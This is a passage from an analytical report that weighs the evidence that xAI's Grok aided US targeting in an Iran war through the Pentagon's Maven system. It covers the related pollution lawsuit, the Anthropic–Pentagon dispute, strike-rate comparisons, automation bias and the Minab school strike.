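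His claim about how much Grok helped is much weaker evidence. He wrote the declaration for one side of a lawsuit, to persuade a court that losing Grok would be dangerous, and it reflected well on a system his office runs. To show that Grok "greatly increased" efficiency, he would need to compare the operation with similar work done without Grok or with Claude instead. The government has published no such comparison and none of the data behind the 2,000 figure.

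A month earlier, on 14 May, he told a House subcommittee that two programmes, Maven and the War Data Platform, had "enabled U.S. forces to strike upwards of 13,000 targets" within weeks. The War Data Platform is the Pentagon's system for supplying combat units and analysts with data. The written version of his testimony, *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), doesn't mention Grok or xAI.

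That omission doesn't show that Grok was unimportant. Stanley named none of the companies that make the Pentagon's language models, and he had no particular reason to single one out. But he credited his office's programmes with enabling the strikes in May, when he was asking Congress to support them, and used almost the same words to credit Grok in June, when he was helping to defend xAI's power supply. Both claims can be true, because many systems contribute to an air campaign and each can be said to have enabled it. That also means the word "enabled" is very little evidence of how much any one system mattered.

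Stanley was also imprecise about speed in the May statement. He wrote that the programmes had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and on the next page that the time needed to coordinate targeting in the Middle East had fallen "from weeks to hours". He may have meant different stages, since a computer can match a weapon to a target in seconds while people take hours to agree on a plan. But he didn't say where either stage begins or ends, and nobody could check either claim without knowing that.

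The later court filings don't strengthen the evidence, because they mostly repeat Stanley rather than confirm the claim independently. The government's October complaint quotes the June declaration, and xAI supported its own statement about targeting by citing declarations already in the court's file.

The Pentagon could be much more specific without revealing secrets about targets. If Maven logs which model handled each request, as such systems usually do, officials could publish how many of the 2,000 targets involved Grok and what it did in those cases. They could also report how often planners rejected its suggestions. Even a low rejection rate, which could mean either that the suggestions were good or that nobody had time to check them, would be more informative than the word "enabled".

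### The NAACP's reply

The NAACP responded the day after the filing, in a statement titled *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk's xAI* (2026). It called the government's security concerns vague and said that "there is no national security exemption to these Clean Air Act claims", but it didn't challenge Stanley's account of the war. It argued that government contractors have to obey the law like everyone else, and that the Justice Department had never disputed that the turbines were causing harmful pollution.

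On that last point, the NAACP was largely right about the June filing. The government's lawyers argued about who decides whether to enforce the law. They noted that Mississippi's regulator had decided the turbines needed no permits, but they didn't try to show that the regulator was correct, and at one point they referred to a violation "assuming any occurred".

The statement about exemptions is a little too broad. The Act's section on hazardous pollutants lets the president exempt a plant from its standards for up to two years at a time, if the technology to meet them isn't available and the exemption serves national security. One of the NAACP's claims falls under that section. But the Justice Department didn't rely on this power in its June memorandum, and it doesn't cover the NAACP's other claims, which concern state permits and the rules for new sources of pollution. Using the power would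 have required the president to make a formal finding about the available technology, and an official's declaration about Grok's value in wartime can't replace that finding.

Other critics disputed that the suit conflicted with federal policy. The legal commentary site Balls & Strikes pointed out that the Clean Air Act is itself federal policy, which Congress enacted after making its own judgement about the public interest. Laura Thoms of Earthjustice said the government's action had nothing to do with national security and was a "desperate attempt" to shield wealthy technology companies, according to ABC News' *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center*. Her claim about motives is hard to test, because the government could sincerely value Grok and also want to help a company whose owner is close to the president.

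The legal question matters well beyond xAI because nearly every major federal environmental law allows citizen suits, according to *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. If the government could end any of these suits without justifying itself to a judge, communities would lose much of their power to act when regulators won't.

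### What the court has decided

The government had to correct its motion within weeks. The Act gives the head of the Environmental Protection Agency the right to intervene, but in June the agency had said it wasn't a party to the dispute. By 8 July the Justice Department had told the court that the agency's administrator, Lee Zeldin, also backed the motion. Kanu and Wittenberg (2026), in *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI*, described this as correcting an apparent mistake.

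Judge Debra Brown had scheduled a hearing on the injunction for 24 August, but it had not taken place by mid-October. On 18 September the government appealed to the Fifth Circuit, arguing that Brown had in effect denied its motion by failing to rule on it. xAI supported the appeal with its brief about targeting. The appeals court refused to pause the case, and Brown later held that the appeal was premature, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026).

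She ruled on the motion on 19 October, allowing the government to join the case but not to dismiss it over the NAACP's objection. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) quotes her finding that there was "no 'fairly possible' interpretation" of the Act that would give the government that power. She also wrote that she didn't share the government's serious constitutional doubts.

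Four days later the government filed its new complaint, which asked her to declare that the suit couldn't go forward over its objection, although she had just rejected much the same argument. The government filed partly because she had told it to submit a formal pleading by that date if it wanted to take part. The complaint may also be meant to prepare for another appeal.

On 30 October Brown denied xAI's own motion to dismiss. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), she rejected xAI's arguments that the NAACP had no right to sue, that the company's turbines were mobile and therefore exempt, and that citizen suits were unconstitutional. On the constitutional point, she reasoned that people who sue in their own name over harm to themselves aren't exercising the president's power. Her finding that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's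 rules is a serious setback for xAI, whose main excuse for not having permits was that the turbines were mobile.

The case was therefore going forward in early November, when Ireland (2026) reported the ruling in *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX's Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*. Brown had not decided whether xAI broke the law, and neither of her October rulings stopped the turbines. Both rulings depended on what the Clean Air Act and the Constitution allow, so she did not need to decide whether Grok had done what Stanley said it did in Iran.

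His declaration could matter most in the decision on the injunction. A judge deciding whether to stop an activity before trial must weigh the harm to each side and the public interest, which includes national defence. In 2008 the Supreme Court lifted limits that lower courts had placed on Navy sonar training to protect marine mammals, giving great weight to senior officers' sworn statements about how badly the Navy needed the exercises. The government could make a similar argument about Grok. If it did, the Pentagon would be defending a supplier's power plant rather than its own training, and the NAACP would have good reason to ask what Grok did and whether another model could do it.

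## What Grok did, and how much AI added

Stanley told the court that Grok helped with the strikes but did not say how. Palantir's demonstrations and documents show which jobs a language model can do inside Maven. The dates of the Pentagon's deals and disputes with AI companies help show which model was in Maven when the bombing began. The strike counts give a rough idea of how much difference the software made.

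### How Maven supports a strike

Maven first combines data on a single map, including satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications. In 2024 Central Command's version drew on 179 sources, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, cited in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, has said that without such tools analysts spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it.

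Image-recognition software then searches the pictures and draws a yellow box around each possible target. A person can confirm or correct the label. Project Maven began in 2017 by using software to detect objects in drone video. Stanley said in September that commanders used to wait hours for new satellite images and now get them in minutes with detections already marked, Defense One reported.

A user who selects a detection can see which aircraft or other forces could strike it and compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then pick one, send the order from the same screen and watch the result. Stanley told a Palantir conference in March that this used to take eight or nine systems. After a strike, Maven can review the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

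Humans decide which targets on the list to strike. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who worked on Project Maven and later led the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, described the process on the Council on Foreign Relations panel *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*. Software may help find a target, he said, but someone must nominate it, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, decides whether to hit it. Officers vet "deliberate" targets ahead of time, but for "dynamic" targets, which turn up during the fighting, the whole process can take less than ten minutes.

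### What a language model could add

Most of these steps don't need a language model. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists the tasks AI tools support in the targeting cycle. Older kinds of software can handle at least part of nearly all of them. The table shows a plausible division of labour, based on descriptions by Palantir and Pentagon officials.

| Step | Image-recognition and data software | Language model |
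|---|---|---|
| Combining data | Puts many feeds on one map | Summarises reports and answers typed questions |
| Detecting objects | Finds, labels and tracks them in images | Looks for patterns across thousands of detections |
| Ranking targets | Sorts them by fixed criteria | Builds a list from a request in plain English |
| Matching weapons | Compares distance, fuel and time to strike | Drafts alternative plans of attack |
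| Approval | Displays the evidence | Drafts the order that a commander will review |
| Assessing damage | Helps compare images of the site | Summarises damage reports and suggests what to hit next |

A Pentagon spokesperson similarly said in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* that Maven can sift through libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action. The Pentagon declined to give examples from Iran.

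Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that Claude worked more like a chatbot on top of existing software than like a program acting on its own. She also said it was not connected to anything that could launch a weapon. If Grok took over the same job, it too would have been reading and drafting.

That work can still affect what a commander decides to bomb, for example if a summary leaves out a doubt or a ranking puts one building above another. The Washington Post reported, according to the Washington Examiner, that Maven and Claude together suggested hundreds of targets in Iran and gave precise locations for them. That is hard to reconcile with Michael's assurance in June that people develop target lists independently of AI. He may have been referring only to the deliberate targets that planners had approved before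 the war, or he may have meant that a suggestion doesn't count as a target until an officer accepts it.

The only public estimate of how much language models speed up targeting comes from an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the government. The official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Together, those gains would make targeting fifty times faster. But the official spoke before anyone had publicly connected Grok with Maven, and "targeting speed" could mean the time for one step or for all of them. Shanahan, who knows the system's history better than most, said it was "a fair question" how much of Maven's work was AI and how much was ordinary merging of data.

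There is better evidence that language models speed up the writing of plans. A Pentagon official told the Washington Examiner that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps had used generative AI to write a set of operations orders for Latin America in about six weeks instead of nine to twelve months. Even six weeks is longer than the 38 days in which US forces bombed 13,000 targets in Iran, so this kind of planning help would have come mostly before the war or in much smaller pieces during it.

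### The break with Anthropic

The Pentagon used Claude before Grok. Anthropic was the first company to put one of the most advanced models on the military's classified networks, and its contract limited how the model could be used. Michael said in an interview with Pirate Wires (2026) that when he took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025 he found "25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do". He said these included planning strikes, which is odd given how Claude was used within days of the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon. According to the appeals court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on "mass surveillance of Americans".

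The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed any lawful use. Michael said he couldn't foresee every exception that a department of three million people might need, and gave the example of a hypersonic missile attack that left 90 seconds to respond. According to him, Anthropic replied that the Pentagon could call whenever an exception came up. Anthropic has called that account "patently false". It says its technology isn't reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons and that the law hasn't caught up with what AI makes possible in domestic surveillance.

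The underlying disagreement was about who decides how the military uses AI. Michael thought the law and the Pentagon's own rules were enough, and that a supplier with a veto could endanger troops. He said that after the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic had asked Palantir how Claude was used and had implied that it might withdraw the software. Anthropic denies this too. It held that a company shouldn't sell its product for uses where it knows the product fails, even to a customer who promises to obey the law.

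The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the courts have split. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company in March and again in August. "The record is slim," she wrote of the government's justification in the court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation while it heard the case, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). On 25 September it upheld that designation two to one, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk.

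Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court hadn't answered by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

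### Claude or Grok

The dispute overlapped with the start of the war, so the exact dates matter.

- November 2024: Palantir and Anthropic announced a partnership to bring Claude to classified networks. CSIS describes Claude as the model behind Maven's language tools from then on.
- 19 February 2026: Claude was still the only model on classified systems, and Grok was available on unclassified ones, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026).
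- 23 February: A defence official confirmed that xAI had signed an agreement to put Grok on classified systems for "all lawful use", as told in Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026).
- 26 and 27 February: Anthropic refused Hegseth's final demand, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products.
- 28 February: The war began. Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*.
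- 4 March: The first 96 hours ended. The same day, Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reported that Palantir would have to replace Claude and rebuild parts of Maven.
- 6 March: The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, which meant by 2 September.
- 17 March: Stanley said it would take more than a month to start moving away from the Anthropic products then in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).
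- 8 April: The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days.
- 1 May: The Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with several companies, including SpaceX, which by then owned xAI.
- Late May: The military still relied heavily on Claude in Maven for its operations against Iran, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), a Bloomberg story.
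- 15 June: The government filed Stanley's declaration that Grok was running in Maven.

Stanley's 96 hours probably fell in the opening days of the war. A later date, after Grok had arrived, would reconcile his declaration with the reports about Claude, but it fits the strike counts less well. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that US forces had hit more than 2,000 targets by 5 March, which is almost exactly what Stanley described. The remaining 11,000 took 34 days, or about 1,300 every four days on average. Hitting 2,000 in four of those days would have required a pace about 50 percent higher. That is possible, but Terrill's report in Air Force Times also places the strikes in the opening days.

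Stanley's own estimate in March counts against another possibility, that Grok replaced Claude during the bombing. If the move away from Anthropic couldn't start for more than a month, it would have started after mid-April, when the 38 days of bombing were over. Grok could quite plausibly have replaced Claude between then and June, which would explain why Grok was in Maven by the time of the declaration, but not how it helped with strikes in early March.

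The third possibility is that both models were in use from the start. xAI had its agreement five days before the war, and the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) says that SpaceX and OpenAI tools had been deployed for military scenarios before the May agreements. But xAI's agreement doesn't show that its model was installed by then. Scientific American reported that any replacement for Claude had to clear strict security reviews first, and Stanley himself told the September conference that approvals to operate on the department's networks were a bottleneck that was "really really hard to get around". CSIS, writing before the declaration, still didn't know which of the new suppliers' models, if any, would become available in Maven. Michael had recently described the department as having been "single-threaded on one vendor".

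Another reading fits the dates more easily but is less flattering to Stanley. He may have cited the strikes to show what Maven's language tools can do, although Claude powered the tools at the time, and credited Grok because it powered them when he signed the declaration. He had some reason to leave Claude out, because the Pentagon was telling another court that Claude was a security risk. But this reading would mean that he made a seriously misleading statement under oath.

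There is strong evidence that Claude was in Maven in the opening days, but only Stanley's word that Grok was. Grok may have had a small role alongside Claude, perhaps in a trial or in one part of the system, but it is very unlikely to have had the main role.

### Twenty-one targets an hour

How much any model contributed also depends on what there was to contribute to. If Stanley's 96 hours were the first four days, the reported totals give these rates:

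| Period | Targets | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 42 |
| Next 72 hours | 1,000 | 14 |
| First 96 hours | 2,000 | 21 |
| Following 34 days | 11,000 | 13 |

The totals are rounded, so the rates are approximate. Still, the campaign's pace clearly dropped after the first day to a third of that day's rate, and then on average barely changed for more than a month. Stanley's figure of 21 an hour is an average of the first day and three much slower ones.

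A planned war would tend to start this way with or without AI. Staffs have months to choose and vet the first targets, and commanders can launch a large part of their missiles and aircraft at once. After that, crews need rest, aircraft need maintenance, and analysts have to find new targets and check the old ones. The opening day is therefore the weakest evidence of how quickly AI can find targets during a war, although most accounts of Maven start with it.

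The Pentagon told Breaking Defense that peak daily use of Maven rose 4,425 percent during the campaign and reached about 20 billion tokens on one day. Classified use rose 89 percent from one month to the next. Yet the daily average stayed at about 320 strikes. If the number of strikes had depended mainly on how much AI the staff used, it should have risen with a roughly 45-fold increase in use.

The Pentagon could reasonably reply that the remaining targets were presumably harder to find once the prepared ones were gone, and that the pace might have collapsed if analysts hadn't had better tools. AI might also have improved the choice of targets without increasing their number. A count of strikes can't show whether either happened.

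The token figures show little about what Grok did. Even on a day with 1,000 strikes, 20 billion tokens would come to 20 million per target, or about 15 million words by Stanley's conversion. Either most of the use had nothing to do with individual targets, or the software was processing the same material repeatedly. Stanley also told a conference in May that workflows run by AI agents used 894 million tokens a day, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation*. He was speaking that day about demand for computing, which is what these figures measure.

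### Iraq in 1991 and 2003

Officials and analysts often compare the Iran campaign with earlier wars to show what AI has changed. CSIS wrote that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before the system existed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, called the opening assault nearly "double the scale" of the one on Iraq in 2003.

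The twofold and tenfold increases can't both be measures of the same thing. If 1,000 targets a day was about twice the pace of 2003, US forces hit about 500 a day long before Project Maven began. A tenfold increase would put the old limit at 100. CSIS's figure may apply to how many targets a staff of a given size can process, but it can't apply to how many an American air campaign can hit.

Older counts are hard to compare because they use different units. David Deptula, an Air Force officer who helped plan the 1991 campaign, later wrote that the first day's plan covered about 150 separate targets. A target might be an airfield or a command centre that needed many bombs. For 2003, the American air command counted aim points, the exact spots where weapons are supposed to land, and recorded nearly 20,000 over 30 days. One airfield can contain dozens of aim points. Other histories count sorties,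 which are flights by single aircraft, many by aircraft that carry fuel or fly escort and drop no weapons.

Stanley gave more than 2,000 munitions for 2,000 targets, or about one each. An airfield or a factory would usually take several, so most of his targets were probably single buildings, launchers or radars, which are much closer to the aim points of 2003 than to the targets of 1991. On that basis, the 2003 campaign averaged about 660 a day and the Iran campaign about 340. RUSI's statement that the United States had never before carried out precision strikes at such a rate may be right about the first day, but it is doubtful for the campaign as a whole.

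Many things besides software determine the count, so this doesn't mean that planning had become slower. Most of the aim points in 2003 were Iraqi ground forces in the path of an invading army, which gave pilots plenty to attack, and the two campaigns used different numbers of aircraft. Before either Maven or language models, guided weapons also rose from less than a tenth of the bombs the coalition dropped in 1991 to about two-thirds in 2003, which let each aircraft hit more targets with fewer bombs.

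Craig Jones, a lecturer at Newcastle University who studies war, made the strongest claim for AI's importance. He told Angelo (2026), in *Trump’s strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*, that strikes of this speed and volume would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" without AI. The record from 2003 suggests that AI's contribution was smaller but still important, because without it the strikes would have needed far more people.

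An Army exercise series supports that version. In 2023 and 2024, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many regard as the most efficient in American history. The corps used about 20 people, while the original cell had more than 2,000. An exercise is easier than a war, since nobody is shooting back and the planners know roughly what to expect, so the reduction may be smaller in combat. But even a commander who needed a tenth or a fifth of the former staff could run several such cells at once or keep one going around the clock.

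Almost all of the exercises also took place before Claude was added to Maven in late 2024, so they are evidence for the value of image recognition and of putting the data in one place. They provide almost no evidence about language models, let alone Grok.

Some of the clearest gains in Iran came from a tool that officials haven't linked to Maven. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told senators in May that a small team had built AI "bots" to convert top-secret intelligence to a lower classification and send it to aircraft crews. *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports that the bots got warnings into cockpits in two or three seconds, which used to take people 20 to 30 minutes. Conley said his command had data showing that this had saved many aircraft, but he didn't present it. He did name a specific task and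 give the time it took before and after, which no one has done for Grok.

### Records that would settle it

The most useful fact would be the date on which the Pentagon gave Grok an authority to operate in Maven. Software needs this formal security approval before it can run on a military network. If the approval came after 4 March, Grok had no authorised part in the first 96 hours, and Stanley's example was about some other model. If it came earlier, Maven's logs could show how the work was split between Grok and Claude. Publishing the date would reveal little to an enemy, since Stanley has already said in open court that Grok runs on top-secret networks.

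To measure what AI as a whole added, outsiders would need to know how many of the 2,000 targets were already on an approved list on 27 February. Wartime software contributed little to finding those, although Maven may have helped to prepare the list. For the other targets, the Pentagon could publish the size of the staff and the median times from detection to nomination, from nomination to approval, and from approval to impact. Those figures could be fairly compared with the same figures for 2003 if both sets counted the same thing, either targets or aim points.

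Even those records wouldn't separate a language model's contribution from that of the rest of Maven. To measure that contribution, planners would have to work through the same set of old intelligence with the model switched on and then off, or with Claude and then Grok. In March the Pentagon began something similar, asking 25 heavy users of AI from five regional commands to compare models from several companies on a platform separate from Maven. A senior official told Bloomberg that different models answered the same questions differently, but wouldn't share scores or rankings. The official said the department might publish the final evaluation.

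## The objection that speed weakens human judgement and endangers civilians

The number of targets struck measures success only if planners identified those targets correctly. Critics of the Iran campaign argue that when software proposes targets faster than people can check them, the additional strikes lead to more mistakes, which commanders discover only after the missiles land.

More strikes would mean more mistakes even if the checks stayed as good as before. If one strike in a thousand hit the wrong building (an invented rate), a campaign of 1,000 strikes would include one such mistake, and a campaign of 13,000 would include 13. A military that doubles its strikes has to halve its error rate to keep the number of mistakes constant, and it has less time for each target.

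Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly for "generating as many potential high-value military targets for strikes as possible". Critics at a Washington hearing on 16 September warned that targeting may move faster than people can verify it (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A guest commentary for RUSI claimed that human deliberation in the Iran campaign had shrunk "to the vanishing point". The fairness of that claim depends largely on how many people were checking the targets.

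### How much time each target gets

The time available to review each target depends partly on the number of reviewers, which isn't public. If ten were on duty at any time, a number chosen purely for illustration, they would have 600 minutes of working time between them each hour. At Stanley's average of 21 targets an hour, each target would get about 29 minutes of one person's attention.

Kane and Chaudhry explain that before a commander approves a strike, American targeting doctrine calls for positive identification of the target, an estimate of harm to civilians weighed against military need, and a legal review. All three must fit within those 29 minutes, which leaves just under ten minutes for each if reviewers split the time evenly.

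| Pace | Targets per hour | Time per target with ten reviewers | Time for each of three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 96 hours | 21 | 29 minutes | 10 minutes |
| First 24 hours | 42 | 14 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 5,000 targets in a day | 208 | 3 minutes | 1 minute |
| 1,000 decisions an hour | 1,000 | 36 seconds | 12 seconds |

The last two rows go beyond what happened in Iran. Kane and Chaudhry report the Maven programme's claim that it has since reached 5,000 targets in a single day. They also report that intelligence officials want to use it for 1,000 "high-quality" targeting decisions an hour.

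Ten minutes may be enough to confirm that a radar has not moved since yesterday, but it is very little time to discover that a building listed as a barracks is now a clinic, which might require a new satellite image or a call to another agency. The averages also obscure the difference between targets that officers vetted before the war and those identified during it.

A commander could add reviewers, but keeping 29 minutes per target at 1,000 targets an hour would take about 480 reviewers on every shift. That would cancel much of the staff saving that made Maven attractive to the Army. But the software also spares analysts hours of collecting data, so ten minutes with Maven could allow more scrutiny than an hour once did, if analysts use the time to question its output.

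### Automation bias

Automation bias is undue trust in a machine's suggestions. GZERO Media describes it as trusting "a fast, confident system more than a slow, skeptical human". It can lead someone to accept a wrong suggestion, or to overlook a problem because the software gave no warning.

Kane and Chaudhry give two military precedents. In 2003 American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. The batteries operated largely automatically, and their crews had learned to trust them. In Gaza, according to the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, Israel's Lavender system flagged some 37,000 people as suspected militants, and reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each. Officers estimated its error rate at 10 percent, which would mean it wrongly flagged about 3,700 people. The Israeli military disputes parts of that report.

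In evaluations by the 18th Airborne Corps in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Out of 100 similar objects, a reviewer who accepted every label would pass on about 40 errors, while one who studied each image afresh would make about 16. Time pressure makes reviewers more likely to accept the labels. The software may well have improved since 2024, but Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon has no independent way to measure whether it has.

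They also worry that language models will make the bias worse, because they write fluently and supply precise coordinates. They cite a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. The benchmark is weaker evidence because models must answer it from memory, whereas Maven gives them documents to work from. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, an information operations officer who works with AI, describes a subtler danger, in which officers keep the final say but increasingly "validate model logic rather than independently challenge it".

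### The Minab school strike

On the morning of 28 February, the first day of the war, the United States hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, with Tomahawk cruise missiles. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that families were racing back to the school to fetch their children. A naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, was less than 100 yards away.

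Sources disagree about how many people died:

- Bloomberg counted more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, according to a Russian-language summary in the Ukrainian outlet Focus by Kalinin (2026), *Провал разведки и технологий*.
- Kane and Chaudhry give 156, including 120 children.
- UN and Iranian officials gave at least 168, more than 100 of them under 12, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*.
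- Iran's ambassador to the United Nations said at least 175, most of them young children.
- Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers, or 182 in all, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.
- RUSI wrote of nearly 200 civilians.

The counts may differ partly because some accounts give 168 as the total and others as the number of children. The two lowest counts date from August and September, when reporters had had more time to check. Even on those counts, the strike killed at least 120 children.

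The cause goes back about a decade. The school building was once inside the Guard's compound, but satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016. The school had its own website and was active on social media, yet American military intelligence still listed the building as a Guard facility. In 2019 an analyst recorded the changes, but in a system not connected to the main database that planners used for targets. Kalinin writes that nobody copied the note across.

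The New York Times (2026) reported that Iran's navy had not been a high priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which concentrated on Iranian missiles, China and North Korea. That may explain why nobody rechecked the agency's data. Officers at Central Command then used the outdated data to produce the strike coordinates, according to the preliminary findings that TRT World summarised.

According to The New Arab, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software had carried repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officers had ignored them for "expediency". If the sources are right, this is the most direct connection between the strike and the argument about speed. Rechecking old entries in the weeks before the war would probably have exposed the error, which had been in a database for years, and the school's website would have been an easy place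 to start. A few more minutes on the morning of 28 February would probably not have been enough.

The Trump administration first blamed Iran for the strike without offering evidence, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). By 11 March a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, and The Washington Post (2026) reported that an intelligence error on the target list was the probable cause. The military opened an independent investigation that month and interviewed service members involved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

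The investigators' findings reached Central Command in April. Egypt Independent reported that an official blamed the subsequent delay on the need to examine failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. According to the Associated Press (2026), the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had hit the school site, but more than 120 days after the strike the government had neither directly accepted blame nor released the findings. Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026). Bloomberg's account in September still relied on Pentagon officials with inside knowledge of the investigation.

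### What AI had to do with it

Investigators considered whether AI models or other data software had caused the mistake. According to Klare, officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and described the strike as "human error in wartime". Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that former military officials told the news site Semafor much the same.

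Other reports give software a larger role. Klare writes that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Bloomberg's sources said that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to find outdated or contradictory intelligence on its own. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the data the military feeds into Maven or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike.

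CNN's sources say officers ignored a machine's warning, while Bloomberg's say they relied on Maven to warn them. Both accounts could be true if the warnings appeared in a system other than Maven. Only Bloomberg's account describes automation bias, with staff trusting Maven to do a check that Palantir says was the military's job.

This evidence best supports the view that people made the original mistake and software carried it forward. AI may still have mattered. RUSI thinks AI tools were "almost certainly" involved in tracking or modelling the target or choosing the weapon, but insists that the failure was human.

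No public evidence links Grok to the Minab strike. Stanley's declaration doesn't identify any of the 2,000 targets, as Common Dreams pointed out. If the 96 hours he cited were the first four days of the war, the school could be among those targets, but that wouldn't show whether Grok had any part in selecting it. Press accounts of the investigation discuss Maven and sometimes Claude, which, according to The New York Times, helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

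### What the critics would change

The critics propose different remedies, and none of the three best-argued cases calls for removing AI from targeting. Patricia Brennan, the Air Force lieutenant colonel who wrote The Washington Institute's analysis, wants to rethink the human role and have analysts question the software. The military would have to train them to do that and give them enough time.

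RUSI puts more weight on accountability. Its researchers want commanders, analysts and technicians to answer for mistakes, in law and in public, even when automation makes it hard to trace who decided what. They also want the military to keep testing and correcting its models and procedures so that errors don't recur. They argue that if software estimates whether a strike would harm too many civilians, the senior officers who accept that risk must know how accurate the estimates are.

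Kane and Chaudhry have the most detailed plan, and they want the Pentagon to adopt AI faster as well as more safely. They would make testing, staff, data and computing power a separate "pace-setting project" with one leader and a budget, and Michael would review its progress every month, as he does for the existing projects. They would give new models quick, provisional security approval but still test separately whether each model does its job. They write that a model whose accuracy has never been shown against human analysts "has no business in a targeting cell".

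They want Congress to pay for independent laboratories to run that test on classified data and repeat it for each new version of a model. The laboratories would also measure how carefully operators examine suggestions at wartime speed. If operators caught planted errors as often at 42 targets an hour as at five, the objection would be much weaker.

Some of these concerns predate the war. In January, *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) responded to Michael's push for rapid adoption by warning that AI filters the options commanders see. Annett and Giordano work at the National Defense University but wrote in a personal capacity. They want doctrine to state where AI may inform or speed up a decision, and to leave responsibility with the commander.

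### The Pentagon's reply

The Pentagon first responds that people approve the strikes. Admiral Cooper has said that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. Task & Purpose quotes two retired generals who support AI on that condition. Joseph Votel, a former head of Central Command, favours using AI to help select targets because it can search far more data than people can. David Deptula distinguishes "between AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling the kill chain".

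The law of war also applies whatever software a commander uses. An attacker must distinguish military targets from civilians, call off attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm, and take all feasible precautions. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that the Pentagon's reliance on outdated intelligence at Minab showed it had failed to take such precautions. If software makes it quick and easy to recheck every target, a military will find it harder to argue that rechecking wasn't feasible.

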